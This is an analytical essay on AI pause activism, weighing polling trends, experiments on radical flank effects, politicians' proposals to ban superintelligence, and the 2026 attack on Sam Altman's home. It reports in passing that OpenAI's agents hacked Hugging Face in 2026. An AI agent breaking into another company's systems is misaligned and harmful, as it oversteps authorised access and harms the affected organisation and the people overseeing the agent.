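Most Americans already supported a pause in AI development before PauseAI's first protests, and the larger protests since then have had no visible effect on national polls. Politicians have moved further than the public. In 2023 the most ambitious of them wanted to license AI developers, while by September 2026 members of the US Congress and the House of Commons were proposing to ban superintelligence. Campaigners probably helped start that change, but most of the politicians who joined later did so after a summer of AI incidents.

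### Polls that repeat the same question

Polls show a trend reliably only if the pollster keeps asking the same question. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains the longest series on AI, with one small change in wording after 2021. Shorter series come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov. MarketingProfs reported YouGov's result for late 2024.

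| Answer tracked | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% (2021), 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024) |
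| AI does more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) |

The only large jump in Pew's series, of 14 points, came between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey, and GPT-4 followed in March. PauseAI's earliest listed protest was in May, and the protests that summer were tiny. New products and the publicity around them explain the jump far better than the protests do. The open letter of March 2023 may also have worried people, but it came from a professional organisation and famous signatories.

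Pew's figure has barely moved since, although London's protests grew from two people to several hundred. The protests may still have had an effect, by offsetting a tendency for people to get used to AI. Americans did become less worried for a while. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, and concern about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, though YouGov found that extinction concern had risen again by mid-2025. PauseAI was expanding throughout the decline, and held protests in thirteen countries in May 2024. If its protests were driving national opinion, concern should have risen in those years.

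Opinion then became more negative on some measures in 2025 and 2026. The 11-point rise that Quinnipiac found had happened by March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos and before the summer's hacks, so those events can't explain it. The protests of that period don't explain a change across the United States either, since the largest was a march of about 300 people in London.

Worry about jobs fits the shift in public opinion better than activism does. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Young adults' general concern about AI has also kept climbing, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Some activists campaign on jobs, but most groups that want a pause talk mainly about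 losing control of AI.

### Did the events of 2026 cause a jump?

In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026). YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in May, and the polling centre AP-NORC put it at 64% in a survey on 24–28 September (Labow, 2026). Between the last two polls, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the leaders of the biggest labs called for a slowdown.

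The pollsters asked different questions, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC survey chose one of the three substantive answers. If Pew's unsure respondents had divided like the rest, about 75% would have said "too quickly" in February, which makes a rise by September look less likely.

Opinion did seem to shift on a different measure. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found concerns about AI rising fast in a poll taken on 18–21 September, ten days after Coxon's resignation and a month before the American walkout. Any jump in concern that September therefore came much sooner after news about AI than after a big protest.

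Majority support for a pause predates the protests. On 3 April 2023, more than six weeks before the first protest on PauseAI's list, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% favoured a temporary pause on systems that could outperform humans at most tasks in the summer of 2025. The two questions are too different to show whether support rose or fell in between, but the protests can't have created the majority that already existed in April 2023.

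The public may also want less than the activists do. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That position is closer to the "pacing" that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed the same month than to the permanent ban StopAI demands. PauseAI's demand is harder to compare with public opinion, because a temporary pause polls well but a treaty could keep one in force for decades.

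### How wording changes the answer

Activists and sceptics can both cite accurate polling on whether Americans worry about AI causing human extinction. When YouGov asked in April 2023 how concerned people were about AI ending the human race, 46% said they were concerned. In August 2025, YouGov showed people eleven possible causes of extinction and let them choose up to three as the most likely. Only 16% chose robots and AI, which came fifth behind nuclear war (55%), climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid.

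Opinion changed somewhat between those dates, but the form of the question probably explains most of the gap. People asked about a single danger can call themselves "somewhat concerned" without comparing it with others, as a list requires them to do. In the April 2023 survey, 25% of people were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion wiping out humanity, but only 2% picked aliens from the list in 2025.

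Some answers in the April survey were also logically inconsistent. Early on, before mentioning any particular cause, YouGov asked about extinction in general, and 43% were concerned. Later, 46% were concerned about extinction from AI alone, and 66% about extinction from nuclear weapons. Naming a cause seems to make people more worried, so the 46% is better evidence that people find the danger believable than that they think about it much.

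Questions about a pause are less sensitive, at least to the changes that YouGov tried. In the same survey it gave each respondent one of three versions at random:

| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions neither the open letter nor its critics | 57% | 22% |
| Mentions the letter and its signatories' fears | 61% | 19% |
| Mentions the letter and its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

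The survey had 1,000 respondents, so each group had only about 330 people and these differences could easily be due to chance. The results differed more from the 69% YouGov had found a few days earlier using the same wording as the middle version. Between the two surveys, YouGov changed the preceding questions and limited the survey to citizens.

Verasight's question was a relatively easy test because it presented the pause as an idea from "some experts" that would last until stronger regulations were in place. It also included a fairly gentle reply from critics, who said the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large benefits. Opponents of a slowdown in 2026 more often argue, as President Trump does, that China would take the lead. A question that included this argument would be a harder test and closer to the debate politicians face.

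### Popular, but almost nobody's priority

Salience is how important people find an issue compared with others, and AI's is very low. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. From January to July 2026, the share naming advances in computers and technology never exceeded 1% (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows it still at 1% in August and September. The August survey began about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack.

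Gallup's question can miss concern about AI, because someone who fears losing their job to AI might well answer "unemployment" or "the economy", which Gallup would not count as a concern about technology. But the post-election poll, which came after the hacks, the resignation and the walkout, also suggests that AI is a top concern for few people. It found that AI drove 1% of votes.

Some invented but realistic numbers show why this matters to a politician. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district and 65% of them (195,000) want AI to slow down. If only 1% of all voters choose a candidate based on the issue, a representative who ignores the majority risks at most 3,000 votes, some of which would have gone to the other party anyway. A representative who sides with the majority risks opposition from an industry that spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores in one primary.

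Most people already think AI is moving too fast, so persuading more people of this would do little to change this calculation. Tripling the number who vote on the issue would do much more. PauseAI's leaders make roughly this argument for building an organised constituency. The polls support their account of the problem but don't show that PauseAI has begun to solve it.

Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. Labow reported that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten respondents thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Depending on how cautious they are, politicians might see an opening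 here or conclude that voters won't reward anybody.

Opinion may also be becoming more partisan. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September survey, the figures were 76% and 54%. The questions differed, so the gap may not have grown from 5 points to 22. But Trump had argued against a slowdown that month, and many voters follow their party's leader. If the change is real, Democrats will find it easier to propose strong measures and Republicans will find it harder, which is bad news for activists who want a treaty to survive a change of government.

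### Experiments with warnings about AI

Polls taken months apart can't isolate the effect of a message, so studies that showed people a warning and measured their reaction are useful. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard that March. Before the event, the median respondent put the risk of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at 50% if developers faced no restrictions. Afterwards the median was 70%, and 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew the least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates the most. The reported statistics suggest a sample of roughly 90.

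A 20-point change is very large, but the study had no control group, and people who go to a talk about existential risk are unusually interested in it. Even before the talk, the typical respondent thought catastrophe was as likely as not. Some may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Comparing answers before and after a single event can't show whether the change would last until an election. The result also may not apply to marches, because the audience heard a full discussion and passers-by see only a few placards.

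*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a stronger design, in which AI experts were randomly assigned to read one of four passages. Three were a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older essay on dangerous technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk, served as a baseline. AI experts are a poor guide to how voters react, but the method would work just as well with voters.

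Neither study tested protest itself. Experiments on other protest movements suggest that news reports of an AI march could win some support. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving one random group an article about the London march of November 2026, giving another an article with the same facts about AI but no mention of the march, and questioning both groups again a month later.

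Such an experiment should measure how important people think AI is, as well as what they think about it, because support for slowing it down is already high and its perceived importance has far more room to rise. It should also ask about the protesters separately, since someone can want regulation and dislike the people marching for it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people whether they supported public campaigns to slow AI, but averaged the answers with those to two questions about government regulation.

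### Counting what politicians will say

Claims that the Overton window has moved usually rest on impressions, but researchers could partly test them by searching Hansard and the Congressional Record for speeches since 2023 that mention superintelligence or human extinction from AI. Their share of all speeches about AI would be a better measure than the raw total, because politicians now talk more about every aspect of AI. Counting speakers instead of speeches would also help, since otherwise many speeches by one enthusiast, such as Alex Sobel, could look like a trend.

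For newspapers, the equivalent measure is the share of AI articles that discuss a pause. A fair count would leave out reports of the protests, because otherwise any march that got coverage would raise the count. Press attention to AI dangers seems to have been patchy even in the summer of 2026. The peer Luciana Berger told Ahmed that she couldn't believe how far down the news she had to scroll to find the OpenAI hack.

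The simplest indicator of what politicians can say is the boldest measure an elected politician has proposed. The list below covers Britain and the United States and may miss bolder ideas from less prominent politicians.

| Year | Boldest prominent proposal | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley: license developers of powerful general-purpose models | Congress did not enact it |
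| 2024 | California state senator Scott Wiener: require a shutdown capability and make developers liable for catastrophes | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it |
| 2025 | Blumenthal and Hawley: forbid companies to deploy advanced AI that has not gone through a federal evaluation programme | Congress did not enact it |
| 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and separately Sobel: ban superintelligence | Congress had not passed the American bill by early December, and the British government opposed Sobel's |

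The two bans proposed in 2026 were the largest step, because the proposals of the first three years would all have let companies keep building more powerful models if they met certain conditions. But proposing a law is much easier than passing one, and the measures that became law in those years were mild. Sanders is also freer than most politicians to take unpopular positions, so his bill is weaker evidence about the mainstream than the letter from more than 70 MPs and peers supporting Sobel's.

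Politicians have taken their strongest action on data centres. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports that San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton, New York State and Thailand have all temporarily halted data centre construction. Officials were responding to objections from residents and to strain on land and electricity grids. Halting construction is therefore already a respectable position for a politician to take, though for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence.

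### The Statement on Superintelligence

A ban had gained prominent supporters before any of those politicians adopted the idea. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support.

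More than 800 people had signed by the launch. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed.

The same institute had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, so its public demand had become far stronger. The mix of signatories was probably more useful to politicians than their number, since a Republican could point to Bannon and a Democrat to Rice. The statement made a ban easier to discuss, but because neither of them held office or had to face voters, it didn't show that an elected politician could safely support one.

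Members of the public could sign too, but a professional organisation with famous contacts did most of the work. If it changed what politicians can say, most of the credit belongs to the institute rather than the volunteers who were marching.

### Did campaigners or AI progress move the window?

PauseAI's leaders think many people keep their worries about AI to themselves because they assume others don't share them. Maxime Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money along with everyone else but are ruined if they lose it alone. Politicians who take an unusual position on AI run the same kind of risk. Visible supporters reduce that risk, as does each politician who speaks up before them, and eventually concern spreads quickly.

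The polls fit the first part of this account, since they show plenty of concern that a movement could bring into the open. They don't show whether people underestimate how common that concern is. A pollster could test this by asking people what they think and what they guess most others think.

ControlAI's experience in Westminster gives the mechanism some support, because early signatories helped recruit later ones. But a self-reinforcing process should speed up, and ControlAI's recruitment slowed. The signatures also came mainly from private meetings, so they are better evidence that politicians look to each other for reassurance than that they look to street protests.

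The rival explanation is that changes in AI itself, rather than activism, made demands that had sounded eccentric sound reasonable. On this account, the systems improved and began to cause serious incidents, and these developments also brought more people to the protests.

Luccioni and LaCroix offer a more hostile version, in which the companies are the source of the alarm. They argue that executives gain from describing their products as a threat to civilisation, because anything that dangerous must also be powerful and valuable. On this view, protesters who repeat the warning help to advertise the technology and draw attention away from the harm it already does. Executives have helped to make extinction a respectable subject, and activists constantly quote them. But the theory doesn't explain the polls very well, since much of the recent worry is about jobs. It was also easier to defend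 when the danger was hypothetical. By July 2026 an AI company's agents had broken into another company's systems, which was alarming regardless of what executives said.

Peers debated an international moratorium in January 2026, and in March Sobel tabled his kill switch proposal and Sanders proposed a moratorium on data centres. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and the hack followed in July, so neither can have started the change in what politicians were saying. The institute's statement and ControlAI's briefings came early enough to have contributed. Steady progress in AI could also have contributed, because legislators could see the products improving.

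The larger shift came later. Sanders's ban, Sobel's bill, the letter from more than 70 parliamentarians and the lab leaders' call for a slowdown all date from the first twelve days of September, within two months of the disclosure of the hack. No protest that summer was nearly big enough to explain so much change so quickly. The timing suggests that AI's own progress and failures were the main cause, followed by the work of professional campaigners, who had prepared some of the proposals that politicians then took up, and lastly by street protest.

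PauseAI could reply that it predicted this, since its strategy depends on having an organisation ready when a crisis comes. Some evidence supports this. After Coxon's warning, dozens of members of Congress demanded various kinds of action, while dozens of parliamentarians at Westminster, where ControlAI had spent two years explaining the issue, backed one specific ban. Comparing Westminster with parliaments that no campaign had lobbied would help to show whether the preparation mattered. If members of those parliaments called for a ban just as readily after July, ControlAI's briefings probably added little.

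## Do radical tactics help or hurt the moderate groups?

A blockade by StopAI might make PauseAI's lawful marches look reasonable, or it might make everyone who protests against AI look dangerous. In studies of other movements, radical tactics usually reduced support for the radicals, and any benefit to moderates was small. Moderate AI groups have probably benefited even less, because few people know them well enough to tell them apart from the radical ones. Being mistaken for radicals has also become riskier for moderates since the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

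### How radicals could affect moderates

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's radical wing helps or hurts its moderate wing. It is positive when moderates gain support, money or influence, and negative when they lose them. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who first studied the effect systematically, notes in *Radical Flank Effects* that radicalism depends on the audience. A group is radical if the people who matter to its success see its aims, language or tactics as illegitimate.

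Radical tactics could help moderate groups by contrast, because someone holding a placard looks more sensible next to someone throwing paint. If radicals cause enough disruption, a government or company may also make a deal with the moderates to end it. Radical tactics would hurt moderate groups mostly by leading people to blame the whole movement for what its radicals do. The authorities may then crack down on everyone, and people who might have joined a march may stay at home.

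### Civil rights donations and armed rebellions

The theory owes much of its reputation to Haines's work on the American civil rights movement, published as an article in 1984 and a book in 1988. He compared the outside income of seven organisations, ranging from the cautious National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. Donations to the moderate groups generally rose from 1957, while those to the two most radical fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had driven white donors towards the moderates.

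Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that 46% of the income figures were estimates or missing. Even complete figures could be explained by donors responding to the moderates' own court victories and peaceful protests.

Haines also argued that fear of radicals helped pass the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, which met long-standing demands of the moderate groups. This matters more for AI activists, who want laws more than donations. But according to Morgan, one of the radical groups Haines had in mind was the Black Panthers, who didn't form until 1966.

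*Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) examined 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Of the 48 campaigns that took place alongside an armed struggle, 46% succeeded, compared with 60% of the 58 that didn't. In such a small sample, that gap could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider, 41% against 60%, when the armed group had come from within the movement.

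The clearest difference between campaigns with and without an armed wing was in turnout. After adjusting for the size of the country, those with an armed wing had about 50,000 participants at their peak, and those without had about 100,000. Larger campaigns were also much more likely to succeed, so violence may hurt a campaign by keeping people away. But Chenoweth and Schock warn that campaigns that fail to attract people may be more likely to produce an armed wing in the first place.

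In a later review, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2023) concluded that organised armed violence seems to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed violence, such as rioting, are less clear. AI safety has no armed wing and isn't trying to overthrow anyone, so these studies provide little evidence on whether a blockade helps PauseAI. They do suggest that a movement relying on numbers has a lot to lose from violence.

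### Experiments on radical tactics

Experiments can separate cause from effect much better, but they mostly measure opinions that people give minutes after reading a description. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. The experiments covered causes on the left and the right, including animal rights and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its activists blocked highways or vandalised property. They saw such actions as immoral, felt less connection to the movement and identified with it less.

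Activists face a dilemma because radical tactics that may hurt a movement can also win attention and put pressure on institutions. Researchers have suggested that a little-known movement might use more extreme tactics at first and become more moderate later. That advice could appeal to AI activists, since very few voters yet see their issue as a priority.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested whether a group's radical tactics help its moderate allies, in one experiment on animal rights with 1,116 people and another on climate with 1,656. Participants read about one group, with randomly assigned tactics and aims, and then about a second, moderate group, described the same way to everyone. In the climate experiment, the first group either held peaceful marches or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and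 threw stones at employees' cars. It wanted either to phase out certain uses of fossil fuels over 15 years or to end all use within one year.

In the animal rights experiment, one group's radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. In the climate experiment, they raised it from 69 to 73 out of 100. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Support rose because participants saw the moderates as less extreme by contrast and identified with them more. But support for the radical group fell by 0.95 points in the animal rights experiment, about four times the moderate group's gain.

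Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. This is the study's most important result for AI, but a more extreme aim might have had more effect. In the climate experiment, participants rated the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the peaceful ones, whereas the two sets of aims differed by only 26 points.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design also favoured a positive result, because people read about the two groups one after the other. Someone who hears about a blockade and then, months later, a march may not compare the two groups. And since everyone read about two groups, the experiments show that a radical ally helps more than a second peaceful one, but not that it helps more than having no ally.

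### Just Stop Oil and the French experiment

The best-known evidence from a real protest concerns Just Stop Oil, which spent a week in November 2022 trying to block the M25 motorway around London. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after that week and found that support for Friends of the Earth rose by about three percentage points, the figure the Climate Emergency Fund cites. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

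That link is more informative than the overall rise, but it may not be causal. People who follow climate news closely would hear more about both groups, and a UN climate summit was under way in Egypt at the time. The research group Social Change Lab wrote in the Big Issue that awareness of the protest made people more likely to support Friends of the Earth. This is a reasonable reading, but the study's design doesn't justify that much confidence about the cause.

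A much larger experiment found no benefit to moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested four actions on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens: a peaceful march, occupying an office building, blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. As the actions became more extreme, people supported the activists less, were less willing to join the climate movement, and were less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax. If the researchers split the sample evenly between the four actions and a control group, each group had about 1,600 people, which is almost certainly enough to detect a gain as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

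Smaller experiments are also split. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about two environmental disputes. A radical wing increased support for the moderates in the British experiment (485 participants), but in the American one (455 participants) its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Haines measured donations, Chenoweth and Schock measured whether campaigns won, and most of the experiments measured opinion. The two papers that Feinberg and Willer worked on are compatible, because radicals can lose support while moderates gain it.

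The studies disagree on whether moderates gain anything and whether the cause suffers. The French result is more pessimistic about the cause than the others. Neither of Simpson and colleagues' experiments found that radical tactics reduced support for the movement's wider goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint hurt the activists' image but not support for climate action. Philippe Joly of the Freie Universität Berlin also found that people disliked obstructive protests without turning against their goals. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that the group didn't turn the public or policymakers against net zero policies, though its effect on support for the climate movement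 was less clear.

The effect on moderates probably depends on the audience and the groups. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades, so people who disliked Just Stop Oil had an obvious alternative. Simpson and colleagues provided the same kind of alternative by describing the moderate group to every participant. They expect the benefit to shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that the radical and moderate groups are really one.

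### Tactics and aims in the AI movement

PauseAI is more moderate than StopAI only in its tactics, though public discussion often treats the two as the movement's moderate and radical wings. The table separates tactics from aims and includes Encode, which helped pass California's transparency law, as an example of a group that is moderate in both.

| Group | Tactics | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Conventional: drafting and negotiating bills | Moderate: safety rules for companies that keep building |
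| ControlAI | Conventional: briefings and constituents' emails | Radical: a ban on superintelligence, though its British statement asks only for binding regulation |
| Stop the AI Race | Lawful marches | In between: a conditional pause |
| PauseAI | Lawful marches and letters | Radical: a global pause under a treaty |
| Hunger strikers of 2025 | Extreme, but harmful mainly to themselves | From a conditional pause (Trazzi) to an end to AI development (Reichstadter) |
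| StopAI | Disruptive: blocking office doors | Most radical: a permanent ban |

StopAI is the most likely of these groups to produce a flank effect, because it alone sets out to obstruct other people. The radicals in Simpson and colleagues' animal rights experiment also kept people out of offices, but they blocked traffic, poured blood over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence as well, so the experiment can't show the effect of blocking doors alone. A blockade is milder than all of these tactics together, so it would probably do less damage to StopAI's image, but it would also do less to make other groups look moderate by comparison.

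Simpson and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt. In both the animal rights and climate experiments, radical tactics raised support for the moderates less when the radicals also had radical aims, as StopAI does, than when they had moderate aims. The gain was 0.05 points rather than 0.42 in the animal rights experiment, and 2.6 points rather than 5.1 in the climate experiment. These differences could be due to chance.

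In the animal rights experiment, radical aims lowered a group's own support by 1.93 points, twice as much as radical tactics did, without significantly raising support for the moderate group. If the public sees a pause as equally extreme, PauseAI's aim loses it support and does little for groups like Encode. Neither experiment tested whether a blockade helps a group like PauseAI, because the moderate group in both had moderate aims.

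However, a pause in AI development may not seem radical to the public. About two-thirds of Americans supported a temporary pause in 2023 and 2025 polls, but ministers and most lab leaders reject one. PauseAI may therefore look moderate to voters and radical to the officials it lobbies, and experiments on the public can't show how those officials react.

PauseAI's leaders think movements need radicals. They draw on the strategist Bill Moyer, who argued that a movement needs people in four roles and tends to stall if one is missing. In their account, radical activists widen the range of politically acceptable policies, while policy organisations brief politicians and PauseAI builds support among voters. Radicals may have this effect over years, which an experiment lasting a few minutes can't rule out. But the bans that politicians proposed in September 2026 followed a summer of hacks by AI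 agents, so it would be hard to credit them to StopAI.

The hunger strikes don't fit the research on extreme protest well. Feinberg and colleagues define extreme protest as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. A fast outside an office is neither, so there is little reason to expect the backlash they found. Some observers may see it as sincere, and others as emotional blackmail or a sign of instability.

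### Can people tell the groups apart?

Contrast works only if people know about both the radicals and the moderates and can tell them apart. Experiments ensure this by describing both to every participant. Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth came close to meeting this condition in Britain, but the AI groups probably don't meet it. StopAI is small, PauseAI's largest marches have drawn hundreds of people, and ControlAI does much of its work in private meetings.

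Their similar names make it harder for outsiders to tell PauseAI from Stop AI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) introduced them as two anti-AI groups with similar names, both facing questions after the attack on Altman. Most outsiders probably can't tell PauseAI from PauseAI US either.

Legislators are better placed to compare radical and moderate groups. An MP who has seen a blockade on the news may be more receptive to a polite ControlAI adviser with a draft amendment. But García Martínez, in an account of ControlAI's briefings, doesn't credit radicals with helping the group get access to legislators.

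No experiment seems to have tested flank effects in the AI movement. The closest study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), concerns how to describe AI's risks to the public, not how to protest about them. Researchers could adapt Simpson and colleagues' design by having people read about either a StopAI blockade or a StopAI vigil, and then about PauseAI. They should have some participants wait a week between the two readings, and ask everyone afterwards which group did what.

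### The attack on Altman's home

At 3:45 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors say he threw the Molotov cocktail and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. The federal complaint alleges that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman (HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home*, 2026). San Francisco's district attorney charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other offences (Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026).

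He has pleaded not guilty. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details emerged in court about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

The authorities said hatred of AI had motivated the attack (Fortune, 2026). *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reported that officers found a document that advocated killing AI chief executives and investors. Someone also fired a gun at Altman's home within three days of the first attack.

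Other threats that year varied widely. On 15 April, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. He said he wanted to warn someone, and police made no arrest. Ellis and colleagues also describe a man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic employees after applying for a job under a false name. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of a city councillor who had supported a data centre project (Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*, 2026). In December, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He was apparently joking because the chatbot's answers had frustrated him, according to AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

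Not all of these incidents count as violence by the AI safety movement. One arose from a data centre dispute and another involved an angry customer, and none of these reports links an activist group to planning any of them.

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man who had been involved with StopAI, part of the movement's radical wing. The group said it had expelled him and alerted the police. That was a responsible reaction, but the incident shows that a group committed to nonviolence can't guarantee that everyone who passes through it will stay nonviolent.

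### How the groups responded

Goldman reported that PauseAI and StopAI both condemned the attack on Altman and said the suspect had never been a member. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

PauseAI disclosed in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the group said none of the messages explicitly called for violence, although one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Discord banned him after the attack.

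Opponents quickly made the link that Simpson and colleagues had warned about. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, called the suspect a "PauseAI member" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026) and described the attack as the predictable result of the movement's ideology. The label is misleading, because anyone can join a public chat server. Tan's broader argument deserves more attention, because the movement's warnings could help convince someone that a few executives are about to kill everyone, and a person who believes that may conclude that violence is justified.

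Activists can't reasonably hide a danger they believe is real, but they can explain why violence would be both wrong and useless. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that killing for a cause makes leaders who support that cause feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. An anonymous critic objected that people worried about extinction were condemning violence mainly because it doesn't work, which is different from not wanting it. The AI Daily Brief collected both comments. The objection doesn't fit PauseAI's statement that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family.

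PauseAI's main safeguards are that it rejects violence and harassment and avoids all disruptive civil disobedience. Its leaders acknowledge that a mass movement could drift or become polarised, and say they designed much of PauseAI's structure to prevent this. These measures give it a clear record to cite against accusations of extremism, but offer less protection against a stranger who reads its material and acts alone. Vetting everyone who joins the Discord server might help a little, but PauseAI needs thousands of volunteers and so has good reasons to keep joining easy.

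### Did the attack cost the moderates anything?

The indirect evidence doesn't suggest a large or lasting loss of support. By the usual estimates, San Francisco's July march was about twice the size of the one three weeks before the attack. In September, dozens of British parliamentarians backed a ban on superintelligence, and sign-ups to PauseAI UK's campaign surged. Politicians would probably have been more careful if they had thought the movement was tainted.

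However, the summer's hacks and Jacob Coxon's resignation were raising support at the same time, which could have hidden some damage from the attack. A better test would compare how many legislators agreed to meet with ControlAI or PauseAI US in the month before the attack and the month after. The groups could probably count these from their calendars and emails.

Access to the labs may have suffered more than access to politicians. Ellis and colleagues report that technology executives have been reconsidering their personal security and how they talk about their products. Guards who have dealt with death threats are likely to treat a stranger with a letter for the chief executive as a danger. Talking to employees outside the office is one of the more promising ways for protesters to influence a company, and this wariness could weaken it.

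### Do small protests invite ridicule?

Some people who share the activists' fears think even lawful protests can do harm. A few dozen people with placards can make a serious argument look like a fringe belief, and hostile commentators can pick out the strangest person or slogan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that countries should enforce an AI ban even at some risk of nuclear war. Opponents have quoted this ever since, and critics of the protests often cite the reaction. One sceptic wanted PauseAI to study how the public sees it before holding more protests.

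Organisers reply that their critics should try handing out leaflets. They say passers-by become more interested when they hear the subject is AI, and that many already dislike AI. In their experience, people who think nothing can change are the hardest to win over. *Go Mobilize*, an essay comparing AI protests with the campaign against genetically modified crops, adds that both attracted far more press coverage than their size would suggest.

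Activists who favor more disruptive tactics, inspired by Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, argue that someone who says "I support the cause but hate the methods" has already agreed with the part that matters. The smaller studies of climate protest fit this argument fairly well, but the French experiment doesn't, because support for the policies also fell.

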